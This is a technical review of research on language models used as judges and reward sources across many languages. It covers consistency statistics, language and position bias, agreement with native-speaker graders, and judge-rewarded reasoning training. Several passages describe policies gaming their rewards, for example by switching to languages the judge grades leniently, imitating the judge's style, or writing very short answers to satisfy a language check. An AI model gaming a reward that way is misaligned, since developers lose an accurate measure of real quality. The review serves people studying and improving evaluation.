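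Aya-Expanse was the only judge trained specifically for many languages. It had the highest kappa on dialogue but accepted the fewest correct maths answers, which Fu and Liu attribute to weak maths training. They conclude that multilingual training doesn't directly improve consistency. The evidence is weak, because Aya-Expanse differs from the other judges in size and many other ways. A fair test would compare the same model with and without multilingual training.

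Judges were usually more consistent when they accepted or rejected answers than when they graded them from 1 to 5. Part of this difference comes from the measure, Fleiss' kappa, which counts a 4 in one language and a 5 in another as complete disagreement, although the two grades would have a similar effect as rewards.

### What a low kappa means when most verdicts are the same

A kappa of 0.24 suggests that GPT-4o's maths verdicts hardly agree across languages. In fact they agree about 80% of the time. GPT-4o accepted 85% of the answers, so two languages would often agree by luck. The probability that both accept is 0.85² = 0.722 and the probability that both reject is 0.15² = 0.023, which makes the expected agreement $p_e$ = 0.745. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the observed agreement:

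$$p_o = p_e + \kappa\,(1-p_e) = 0.745 + 0.235 \times 0.255 = 0.805$$

The same calculation for two other results from Fu and Liu shows how misleading kappa can be here:

| Judge and task | Accepted | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 74.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, summarization | 65.6% | 0.54 | 54.8% | 79.3% |

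GPT-3.5 has the lowest kappa in this table but the highest raw agreement. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.54 on summaries, the highest Fleiss' kappa of any of the five judges, but did so while rejecting a third of the correct answers.

When every answer is correct, kappa mainly measures whether a judge rejects the same questions in each language. By the figures above, if GPT-4o rejected a maths answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another language 35% of the time, compared with 15% for answers in general. So most of its rejections depended on the language version as well as the question. One verdict in five changes between two languages, which is a real problem but a smaller one than the headline suggests.

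The figure for Telugu needs similar caution. A judge that accepts every English answer has a kappa of zero between English and any other language, even if it accepts 95% of the answers in that language.

The bigger limitation for use as a reward is that the judges were shown only correct answers, so the acceptance rates are true-positive rates and the false-positive rates are unknown. Aya-Expanse's true-positive rate on maths was 56%, so its $J$ could be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.56. It could be a usable judge or one that makes the policy worse. A judge that accepted every answer would have scored 100% on this test, with perfect agreement across languages, but a policy could learn nothing from it.

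In a follow-up, *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) paired each question at random with a right or a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of proposed story endings correctly, with a kappa of 0.29 across languages. These numbers are consistent if Fu and Lu computed kappa on whether each verdict was right. Nearly all the verdicts were right, so the data are one-sided again, and the raw agreement is about 93%. If they had computed kappa on the accept-or-reject verdicts, it would be at least 0.78 with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because a judge that is right 94.6% of the time can give different verdicts in two languages on at most 10.8% of items.

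### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on pairs of right and wrong answers in 15 languages. They used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. For each of 11,478 questions, a judge saw the right option and one wrong option and had to reply "1" or "2", with no explanation or ties allowed. The judges included OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and M-Prometheus, an open model trained to grade in many languages.

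When the question and both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than chance. The amount of available training text does not fully explain this order, because judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more text. Similarity to English may also matter. The judges' ranking was similar across languages, so an English test is useful for choosing between them, but not for estimating how accurate the chosen one will be in Swahili.

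The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Zhou, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the cultural and social content of psychology, business and similar subjects. The gap may also be smaller in maths because numbers and symbols need no translation, which leaves the judge less unfamiliar text to read in each option. That advantage would shrink if the judge had to follow a page of reasoning in Yoruba.

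These results also partly test the judge's own knowledge, because choosing between two exam options amounts to answering the question. The wrong options came from the exam. A policy's wrong answers may be harder to spot, since they often come with reasoning that looks plausible.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) introduced Judge-LS, a test that uses longer answers. It starts from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers to English instructions, in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better. In about three quarters of the pairs, the worse answer is meant to mislead the judge. Yin had GPT-4.1 Mini translate every pair into Chinese and also into a mixture of Chinese and English, telling it to preserve all mistakes. Four judges then compared the answers in both orders and could declare a tie. The test produced 13,408 verdicts, including those on some pairs of equal answers.

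| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in mixed text | Verdicts changed, English to Chinese | Verdicts changed, English to mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

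(A tie counts as half right.)

All four judges were most accurate in English. Accuracy fell by less than the share of changed verdicts because some changes corrected mistakes. If ties count as wrong, translation into Chinese turned about 10% of GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

When Yin only swapped the order of the two English answers, the judges changed their preference in 9.3% to 15.0% of cases. Translating a pair into Chinese changed verdicts about as often but, unlike swapping, also made every judge less accurate.

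In training, this would weaken the reward signal without reversing it. If a policy's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, the expected reward for the better answer in a pair equals the judge's accuracy, and the expected reward for the worse answer is one minus that accuracy. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the judge, the expected difference between them is 0.58 in English and 0.46 in Chinese.

The translations may account for part of the loss. If GPT-4.1 Mini corrected the flaw in a worse answer while translating it, the recorded verdict would no longer apply to the Chinese version. An automatic check for missing text and altered numbers flagged 19 of the 419 items. Without those items, between 9.1% and 13.8% of verdicts still changed. But no bilingual reader checked whether the translations preserved the meaning, and the automatic check would miss a corrected error in logic.

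### Do judges prefer English?

A judge can be less accurate in Chinese without being biased against Chinese answers. To test for bias, researchers must have the judge compare answers in two languages.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues showed judges one option in English and the other in a second language. Sometimes the English option was right and sometimes the other one was. If a judge picks the right option 90% of the time when that option is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Swahili, the judge has a 20-point preference for English. When the question was in English, most judges preferred English options, even though the prompt told them to disregard language.

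When the question was in the target language, the results were mixed. Aya-Expanse still nearly always chose the English answer, M-Prometheus nearly always chose the one in the target language, and several other judges' choices varied by language. Training usually resembles this second set-up, since a policy learning to reason in Thai gets Thai questions, so a developer can't assume that the judge will favor English. The result for GPT-5.1 is less certain than the others because, to save money, it was given each mixed pair in only one order.

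Yin compared answers of equal quality instead. The judges saw the better English answer next to its own Chinese translation, so the correct verdict was a tie. They declared a tie in most cases, and when they didn't, all four chose the Chinese version more often:

| Judge | Tie | Chinese version wins | English version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
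| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Yin concludes that the main problem is instability when the language changes and not a general preference for English.

Both results can be true, even of the same judge. A judge might know the answer to 80% of the exam questions and favor English only on the rest, where it always picks the English option. It would be right every time the correct option is in English and 80% of the time when it isn't, which is a 20-point preference for English. Given an answer and its translation, this judge could still recognize that they match and declare a tie.

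The two tests also had no judges in common. The judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* had to choose one answer, so even a slight preference decided the verdict, while Yin's judges could declare a tie. Yin studied only Chinese, for which models have plenty of training text, whereas *Fairness or Fluency?* included Swahili and Yoruba.

Comparing answers directly can reveal a bias that grading them one at a time does not. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (2026) tested whether a judge penalizes cautious wording in several languages. When the judge graded answers one at a time, it was 99.8% accurate and treated cautious and assertive answers alike. When it compared two equally correct answers, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. An early pilot had found a large penalty for caution in single answers, but this mostly disappeared once the researchers repaired faulty templates in some of the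 languages, which shows that an apparent language bias can come from the test itself.

Which result matters more for training depends on how well the policy is doing. On hard questions that the judge can't solve either, the judge's language preference may decide which answers get the reward. Once the policy gets nearly everything right, its answers are closer to Yin's equal pairs. Most verdicts are then ties, but the rest still matter because GRPO magnifies small differences between otherwise equal answers. With ties counted as half a win, Claude Haiku's verdicts would give a Chinese answer an average score of 0.56 against the same answer in English.

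Judges that grade one answer at a time can favor other languages over English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompted judges and four reward models, which are models trained to output a numerical score, on good and bad answers from an English benchmark and its translations into 22 languages. The prompted judges' average grades for the same content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew got the highest grades, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models scored English lowest, and their scores tended to be higher for languages with less available text (rank correlation −0.81). Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

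The prompted judges had instructions in the language they were grading, so differences between the translated instructions may have affected their grades. But the reward models had no instructions, and they showed the pattern more strongly.

This leniency can let bad answers through. Zhou, Resck and colleagues set one pass mark for all languages, at the median score. The share of answers that passed then differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages, even though the reward models ranked the good answer above the bad one in over 90% of pairs. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, a reward model correctly scored the answer that challenged this premise above the one that accepted it. But the answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

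A training program that uses a single pass mark to accept or reject answers will therefore have a higher false-positive rate in some languages than in others. If the program uses the scores directly and the policy mixes languages, the policy can raise its reward by switching to a language that the judge grades more leniently. Zhou, Resck and colleagues pointed out this risk but did not train a policy to test it.

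Their result contradicts a common view, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues repeat, that judges give lower scores to answers in low-resource languages. A possible explanation for both is that judges are less certain about every answer in an unfamiliar language, so they score good answers lower and bad answers higher. A test that contains only correct answers, like that of Fu and Liu, would show the lower scores but not the higher ones. No one has yet tested this explanation directly.

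### Does unfamiliar text explain the preference?

Earlier research on English found that judges tend to favor text that they find predictable. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model would have assigned a high probability to each word of a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the word pieces that the model reads. If text in low-resource languages has higher perplexity, a judge's preference for English might only be a preference for predictable text.

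Zhou, Luo and colleagues used their mixed-language pairs to test whether perplexity explains a judge's preferences. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each option in the judge's own style, so that unusual phrasing would not distort the result. They then measured the judge's perplexity on the words that carried the answer. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between perplexity and preference was between −0.3 and −0.4, so the judge tended to favor more predictable options, but perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

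One regression predicted the judge's preference from perplexity alone, and a second also included the language. Including the language improved the prediction, most for Yoruba and much less for Chinese. So the judge disfavored Yoruba for some reason beyond perplexity. The size of this effect is uncertain, because any error in the perplexity measurements would make language look more important than it is.

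In single-answer grading, answers in unfamiliar languages got higher scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues summed surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, over the whole answer instead of averaging it per token. Across languages, higher surprisal went with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.81), but within a single language, chat answers with higher surprisal tended to score lower. A judge may therefore be lenient toward an unfamiliar language as a whole and still prefer the more predictable of two answers in that language. In this study too, language still helped predict the score after the researchers accounted for surprisal.

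### Position, length and self-preference

Judges' preferences for certain positions, for longer answers and for text like their own also vary with language, but the studies disagree about how.

The order of the answers can affect a judge in two ways. The judge may favor one slot, or it may change its verdict when the answers swap places without favoring either slot overall. Yin found that the share of changed verdicts rose from 12.1% in English to 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text. For Gemini, it more than doubled, from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed text. This matters because many policies switch languages mid-answer.

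*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damaged good answers in four languages, for instance by deleting sentences or changing numbers, so that the better answer was known in advance. A small Qwen judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first for 63% to 67% of pairs in English, Hindi and Arabic, but for only 48% in Swahili. It showed little preference for the first or second answer in any language. The test used only ten original answers per language, so the percentages are rough.

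*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges in seven languages and found that English, Norwegian and Spanish had the strongest bias toward the answer shown first. In those languages, the judges picked the first answer about 20 percentage points more often than the second, compared with 7 to 9 points in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Position bias is therefore not always strongest in low-resource languages. The comparison is imperfect because the English part of the test had more questions and used answers from older models.

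Showing each pair in both orders cancels the judge's bias toward one position, but it can't recover a preference when the verdict changes with the order. Each answer then gets half a win, and the comparison gives the policy no training signal. If the judge behaves as KC's did in Swahili, this could happen to a large share of the pairs.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges' preference for longer answers with people's, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people in 60.2%. Judges exceeded people by 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, but not in Hindi or Yoruba. When KC lengthened answers by repeating sentences, however, the judge preferred the padded version more often in Hindi (10 of 40 verdicts) than in English (3 of 40). The two findings are compatible because the extra length in a real answer may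 add information, which repeated sentences don't. With 40 verdicts per language, the difference could also be partly luck.

Length bias is likely to affect training in any language where it occurs, because answers in a group differ in length and the longer ones would get higher advantages.

In nine of the twelve pairings that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, judges favored answers from their own model family by 5 to 11 percentage points more than people did. This self-preference was largest for overall quality and naturalness. During GRPO training, however, all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so a bonus shared equally by all of them cancels out. Self-preference affects training only if some answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others do, in which case the policy may learn to imitate the judge's style.

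## Comparisons between judges and human graders, language by language

To find out how often a judge is wrong, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people who speak the language. Tests with translated answers can show that a judge is inconsistent, but they rarely measure its error rate.

### How often researchers check their judges

The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined how researchers validate judges outside English. Of the 33 papers it found on multilingual settings or low-resource languages, 23 compared the judge with human grades or other trusted labels in at least one language. Two tested only the judge's consistency, and eight did not check the judge.

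One paper built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers that made no such comparison used judges on low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba, and no paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

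The survey recommends validating the judge in each language where it will be used, having people grade at least a sample of the answers, and reporting who those people are and what they know about the language and subject. It also recommends using an established automatic measure instead of a judge when the measure works equally well, and treating knowledge of a culture as separate from knowledge of its language. The survey probably missed some relevant work because it used a November 2025 copy of the archive and did not search for the names of individual languages.

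### Early results with GPT-4

The first large comparisons used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so their exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade about 7,400 texts in nine languages. The texts were summaries, passages that filled a gap between two others, and documents written from a short prompt. Three people also graded each text on qualities such as whether it sounded right to a native speaker.

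In English, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority almost as well as the humans agreed with one another (0.97 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect). In Japanese, the figures were 0.78 and 0.91. The gap was also fairly large in Czech and Chinese. GPT-4 gave most texts the top score, even when the human graders disagreed or gave lower scores. Because most of the texts were good, a judge that always gave the top score would also have agreed with people much of the time. GPT-4 may also have favored the texts because the system that wrote them ran on GPT-4.

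Hada and colleagues then shuffled 10% of the words in a smaller set of texts. GPT-4 did not lower its naturalness scores for the Chinese or Japanese documents that had been written from a prompt. Flexible word order in those languages may explain part of this, but a judge that misses scrambled sentences can't be used to train a policy to write well.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language, half of them about local culture and the rest about health and finance. GPT-4 and three native speakers compared each of 21,690 pairs of answers. They also scored 2,880 single answers for language quality, task quality and invented facts.

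| Task | Questions | Kappa among humans | Kappa between GPT-4 and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer | All | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| | Health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| | Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one answer | All | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| | Health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| | Cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 did nearly as well as people at choosing between two answers to health and finance questions, but much worse at scoring single answers. Its agreement with people on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia. On pairs of answers, agreement was lowest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

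When the human graders found invented facts in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of cases, while people did so in 53%. In the examples the researchers read, invented facts stated confidently tended to mislead GPT-4. During training, such a judge would reward the more convincing of two false answers.

GPT-4's overall ranking of the models was fairly close to the human ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.76 for the pairwise task. But ranking models is easier than supplying rewards, because a ranking averages many judgments of models that differ widely in quality. In GRPO, the judge has to distinguish between several answers by the same policy to the same question.

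### Grading fluency is easier than grading cultural knowledge

A judge can agree closely with native speakers on one criterion and hardly at all on another. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked models questions such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Native speakers and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded 1,238 of the answers on a scale from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.83 for language quality but 0.11 for faithfulness to Igbo culture, because Gemini gave far higher scores than the native speakers did.

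Poor command of Igbo can't fully explain this, because a third of the prompts were entirely in English and most of the models' cultural errors already appeared on those prompts. More likely, the judge knew too little about the culture to recognize a wrong answer. In reinforcement learning, a policy graded by this judge could learn to write fluent Igbo while inventing the customs it describes.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) gave a judge an even harder task, marking the passages that contained cultural errors in AI-generated stories for five African communities. The judge marked much the same passages in all three runs, with an average overlap score of 0.78 out of 1. Its overlap with the passages that people marked was only 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for isiXhosa. The score required exact boundaries, but giving credit for partial overlap raised it only to 0.20 and 0.17. The human annotators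 also agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with itself, so part of the mismatch may come from them. Getting the same result from a judge several times is therefore weak evidence that the result is right.

Agreement is usually higher when the judge has a simple choice to make. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges decided whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, including Arabic and Turkish. In Igbo, agreement was notably lower and varied more between judges, so judges can be less reliable in a low-resource language even when the task is easy.

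In *AfriGuard* (2026), human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a judge's safety labels for answers in African languages. Such a check can overstate a judge's accuracy if reviewers see its labels first, because they may accept labels they would not have chosen themselves. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the judge's verdicts. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers in their own language, and their kappas with the judge were 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65. Agreement was about the same in all three languages, but models have plenty of training text in each, and one annotator per language is too few to detect small differences.

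High overall agreement can also hide errors in judging tone. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge decided whether English and Swahili answers meant the same thing, and a native Swahili speaker agreed with it 95% of the time. The judge treated "they're still learning" and *ni utoto tu* ("it is just childishness") as similar, but the annotator marked them as different because *utoto* is harsher. Such errors would rarely matter in a maths solution but could matter in advice.

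*M-GATE* (2026) provides evidence that part of the difficulty for judges is reading the language. In this test, models translate English text into another language and back, and the judges see only the final English version. They agreed with human graders at least as closely on low-resource languages as on high-resource ones. However, the judges can't directly grade the translation into the other language, and they may miss its errors if those disappear in the translation back.

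### Lenient judges and strict ones

The judges tested by Hada, Watts and Uzor all gave higher scores than human graders did. This fits the finding from Zhou, Resck and colleagues that judges scored the same content higher in lower-resource languages. But some newer judges have been stricter than native speakers.

In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded 100 samples of language-tutoring answers across ten African languages. Native speakers gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 on most criteria, especially teaching quality and linguistic accuracy. Their scores were closer to GPT-5.2's for coherence and naturalness. The gap was larger for Yoruba and Zulu than for languages such as Amharic and Somali.

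*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that a judge was similarly strict on factual questions. Five multilingual researchers rated 972 answers in six languages without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with about 80% of their ratings. On one set of questions, it accepted the same share of answers as people did in English and Korean, but the share was 11 percentage points lower in Chinese and 14 lower in Hindi. With about 50 answers per language, 14 points is only seven answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agreement was lowest, at 69%, on exam questions from MMMLU, which shows that factual questions aren't always easy to grade.

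The difference in strictness may depend on what the judge can check. A judge may accept any fluent description of a custom it lacks information about, but reject a correct answer phrased in an unfamiliar way when checking for a particular fact. The studies can't confirm this because they used different judges, tasks and graders. The human graders may also have been lenient in some studies and strict in others. Developers therefore have to measure whether a judge is too lenient or too strict for each language and task.

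### Judges that see a reference answer

Two studies found good agreement when the judge could compare each answer with a correct one. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used law exams from the University of Zurich. Three language models separately scored each answer against a professor's model solution, and the lowest score counted.

Three legal experts graded 50 of the answers, 37 in German and 13 in English, on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, two experts differed by about two points, and their weighted kappa was 0.49. When compared with each expert in turn, the judge came closer to the average score of the other two experts on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

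Combining models was important. Used alone, Qwen3-32B won only 53% of these comparisons, compared with 51% for a rule that gave every answer 3 points. A developer who replaces the three-model judge with a single small model to save computing power can't assume it will perform as well.

Fan and colleagues report that language had no statistically significant effect on four judges that they tested separately. Their test checked whether the judges scored one language higher or lower than the experts did. It did not check whether the judges were equally good at telling better answers from worse ones in both languages. The correlations between the judges' scores and the experts' average scores bear on that question:

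| Judge | Correlation in English | Correlation in German |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

All four judges tracked the experts more closely in English than in German. With only 13 English answers, the differences could be partly luck. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for DeepSeek-R1's difference, but this is weak evidence because that difference is the largest of four. The English and German questions also came from different exams. The study supports using judges with references in German, but German is a high-resource language, so the result may not hold for Swahili.

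Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026), in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, checked a judge they used to supply training rewards. The judge, a small model called Qwen3-4B, accepted or rejected a policy's answers to questions about long documents by comparing them with reference answers. The training documents covered 31 natural languages.

On 250 examples, the judge agreed with human annotators 84.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Agreement ranged from 82% to 88% across five kinds of task, including summaries and questions that required several reasoning steps. The reported false-positive rate was 14.4% and the false-negative rate 16.0%, which gives a $J$ of about 0.70.

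By the theory of random errors, this is good enough for the policy to improve. But if all eight answers in a training group are wrong and the judge's errors are independent, it still accepts at least one of them 71% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.144)^8 = 0.71$$

Ramos and colleagues did not break down the human comparison by language because they had too few examples in each. If 250 examples were spread evenly over 31 languages, each language would have about eight. The judge could have failed completely in one language and still reached nearly the same overall agreement.

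As a substitute, they compared the judge, Qwen3-4B, with two larger models on 10,000 examples each. Its agreement with Qwen3-32B was above 88% in every language group they reported, and with Google's Gemma-3-27B at least 82%. Qwen3-4B is therefore unlikely to have a severe weakness in one language that the larger models don't have. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that all three models share, which are most likely in languages where none of them had much training text.

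### How human disagreement limits measured agreement

Even a perfect judge will disagree with people who make mistakes. Suppose half of a set of answers are right and half are wrong, and each human grader labels 85% of them correctly, with independent errors. The expected agreement is then:

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two human graders | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| A perfect judge and one human grader | 85.0% | 0.70 |
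| A perfect judge and the majority of three graders | 93.9% | 0.88 |

Under these assumptions, a perfect judge's kappa with one grader is the square root of the kappa between two graders:

$$\kappa_{\text{judge, human}} = \sqrt{\kappa_{\text{human, human}}}$$

Disagreement among human graders limits how often a judge can agree with them, but that limit is higher than the rate at which the graders agree with one another. A judge that only equals the graders' rate may therefore still make many mistakes.

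Agreement between a judge and a human grader can have a low ceiling when the criteria are subjective. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian annotators graded dialogues written by a model, and the kappa between annotators was 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency. By the formula, even a perfect judge would be expected to reach kappas of only about 0.62 and 0.57 with one of these annotators. The researchers also tested the judges in Finnish and Hungarian, without human grades for comparison, and the scores for coherence and fluency varied widely.

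For the Indian languages, disagreement among the human graders explains only part of GPT-4's low agreement with them. The human kappa for single answers was 0.49 (table above), so a perfect judge would have reached about 0.88 with the majority of three graders. GPT-4 reached 0.31. In this simple model, GPT-4 is right about 68% of the time and each human is right 85% of the time. These figures are approximate because two of the three scales had more than two grades.

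The ceiling also affects how to read the law exam results. When one expert's scores are noisy, a steady judge can predict the average of the other two experts' scores better than that expert does. A judge that does this may still make consistent mistakes.

The calculation assumes that each answer has a correct label and that graders err independently. If native speakers disagree because they have different tastes or speak different dialects, no judge can agree with all of them. If they make the same mistake, a correct judge will appear to be wrong. Shared mistakes are plausible in the Indian study, because some annotators found invented facts hard to identify and checking them required searching online.

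### Why a policy in training is a harder test

In nearly all of these comparisons, the judge graded answers from models that had not been trained to maximize its scores. During such training, a policy can drift toward the kinds of answers that the judge grades incorrectly.

A sample of a few hundred answers can miss such a failure. Suppose a judge always accepts wrong answers that contain a certain Swahili phrase, and the phrase appears in one of every 1,000 wrong answers. A check on 250 answers, half of them wrong, has an 88% chance of including none with the phrase. In a training run with five million answers, about the size of the one for DeepSeek's first reasoning model, the judge would reward roughly 2,500 wrong answers with the phrase if half of all answers were wrong.

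A judge's accuracy can also fall when the answers change in ordinary ways. Fan and colleagues found that their judges matched the experts less well on answers written by people, because the judging prompt was designed for answers written by models. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, the judge agreed with people on 82% of answers written in the requested language, but on only 74% of those in another language and 70% of those that mixed languages. A policy that starts to switch languages during training would therefore produce more answers that the judge grades less reliably.

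*MENLO* (2025) collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, with human ratings of how native-like each answer was. It trained a judge that agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, then used judges of this kind to supply rewards. The policy's writing improved, but the judges' ratings still differed from people's. To find out whether such a gap grows during training, developers would need native speakers to grade new answers from the policy at several points, including the answers the judge rates highest.

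## Training runs that use a judge to teach reasoning in many languages

The most direct way to test whether a judge helps is to train the same policy twice, with and without the judge's verdicts in the reward. Two research groups did this for mathematical reasoning in several languages. Both kept a rule-based check of the final answer and used the judge to grade the reasoning trace against an English solution.

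### SP3F: a judge that sees an English solution

Sutawika and colleagues applied their method, Self-Play with Privileged Pairwise Feedback (SP3F), to the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The training questions were competition maths problems with worked solutions in English. GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, translated the questions and solutions to create a training set in 18 languages, ranging from English and Spanish to Telugu, Swahili and Yoruba.

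In the first stage, the policy learns to imitate the translated solutions, so that it gets at least some questions right in each language. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which handles each question as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. A program checks whether each answer has the right final result, the required format and the right language.
3. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, compares every pair of answers in both orders. It sees the question, the two answers and the original English solution, and picks the answer closest in meaning to that solution.
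4. The program adds each answer's win rate to the results of its three checks.

The reward for answer $i$ is therefore

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{accuracy}} + r_i^{\text{format}} + r_i^{\text{language}} + \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \succ j)$$

The first three terms are each 0 or 1, and the win rate lies between 0 and 1. The judge is called privileged because it has the English solution, which the policy lacks. Using win rates also reduces the harm from cyclic preferences.

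An answer passes the language check if at least 70% of it is in the target language, which allows for mathematical symbols. Sutawika and colleagues found that a reward proportional to this percentage led the policy to write very short answers, because these could easily reach 100%.

The judge matters most when the policy can't solve a problem. If all eight answers to a Telugu question are wrong but are in Telugu and correctly formatted, each gets a reward of 2 without the judge, and the policy learns nothing from them. With the judge, an answer that wins six of its seven comparisons gets 2.86, and one that wins a single comparison gets 2.14. SP3F uses Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group's average reward (2.5 here), so the two answers' advantages are +0.36 and −0.36.

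This extra information requires 56 judge calls per question. The run used 32 questions per step for 500 steps, so it needed about 900,000 calls in total.

### What the judge adds

Sutawika and colleagues compared SP3F with the same training without the judge. They used two maths tests, MGSM and the harder MT Math100, and two tests on other subjects, Belebele (reading comprehension) and Global MMLU Lite (general knowledge).

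| Test | After imitation only | Reinforcement learning without the judge | Reinforcement learning with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 33.7% | 65.3% | 72.5% |
| MT Math100 | 26.7% | 44.5% | 56.8% |
| Belebele | 12.9% | 68.2% | 67.5% |
| Global MMLU Lite | 13.5% | 53.2% | 50.8% |
| Average accuracy | 21.7% | 57.8% | 61.9% |

The rule-based rewards raised average accuracy by 36 points, and the judge added another 4. The judge helped with maths, the subject of the training questions, but slightly lowered scores on the other two tests. On Global MMLU Lite, accuracy fell by 9 points in Arabic and 7 in Bengali but rose by 2 to 3 points in Japanese and Korean. Sutawika and colleagues suggest that limiting how far training moves the policy might prevent such losses.

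Some of the largest gains in maths were in low-resource languages, but so were the largest drops in the use of the target language (each cell shows the result without the judge, then with it):

| Language | MGSM accuracy | MT Math100 accuracy | MT Math100 answers in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.0% → 93.1% | 61.6% → 67.8% | 100% → 100% |
| German | 75.1% → 82.7% | 52.4% → 62.0% | 86.9% → 92.0% |
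| Bengali | 53.5% → 68.2% | 29.9% → 48.1% | 88.9% → 74.6% |
| Telugu | 14.3% → 34.1% | 12.6% → 35.9% | 97.2% → 68.2% |
| Swahili | 12.2% → 20.5% | 11.9% → 27.1% | 96.0% → 77.4% |

On MGSM, nearly all the Telugu and Swahili answers stayed in the target language, so the policy got better at solving these problems in those languages. The gains on MT Math100 are harder to interpret because accuracy counts correct answers in any language. With the judge, the policy used the target language less often in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Swahili, Telugu and Thai, and slightly more often in the ten other non-English languages. Part of the gain in Telugu may therefore come from answers that switched to English.

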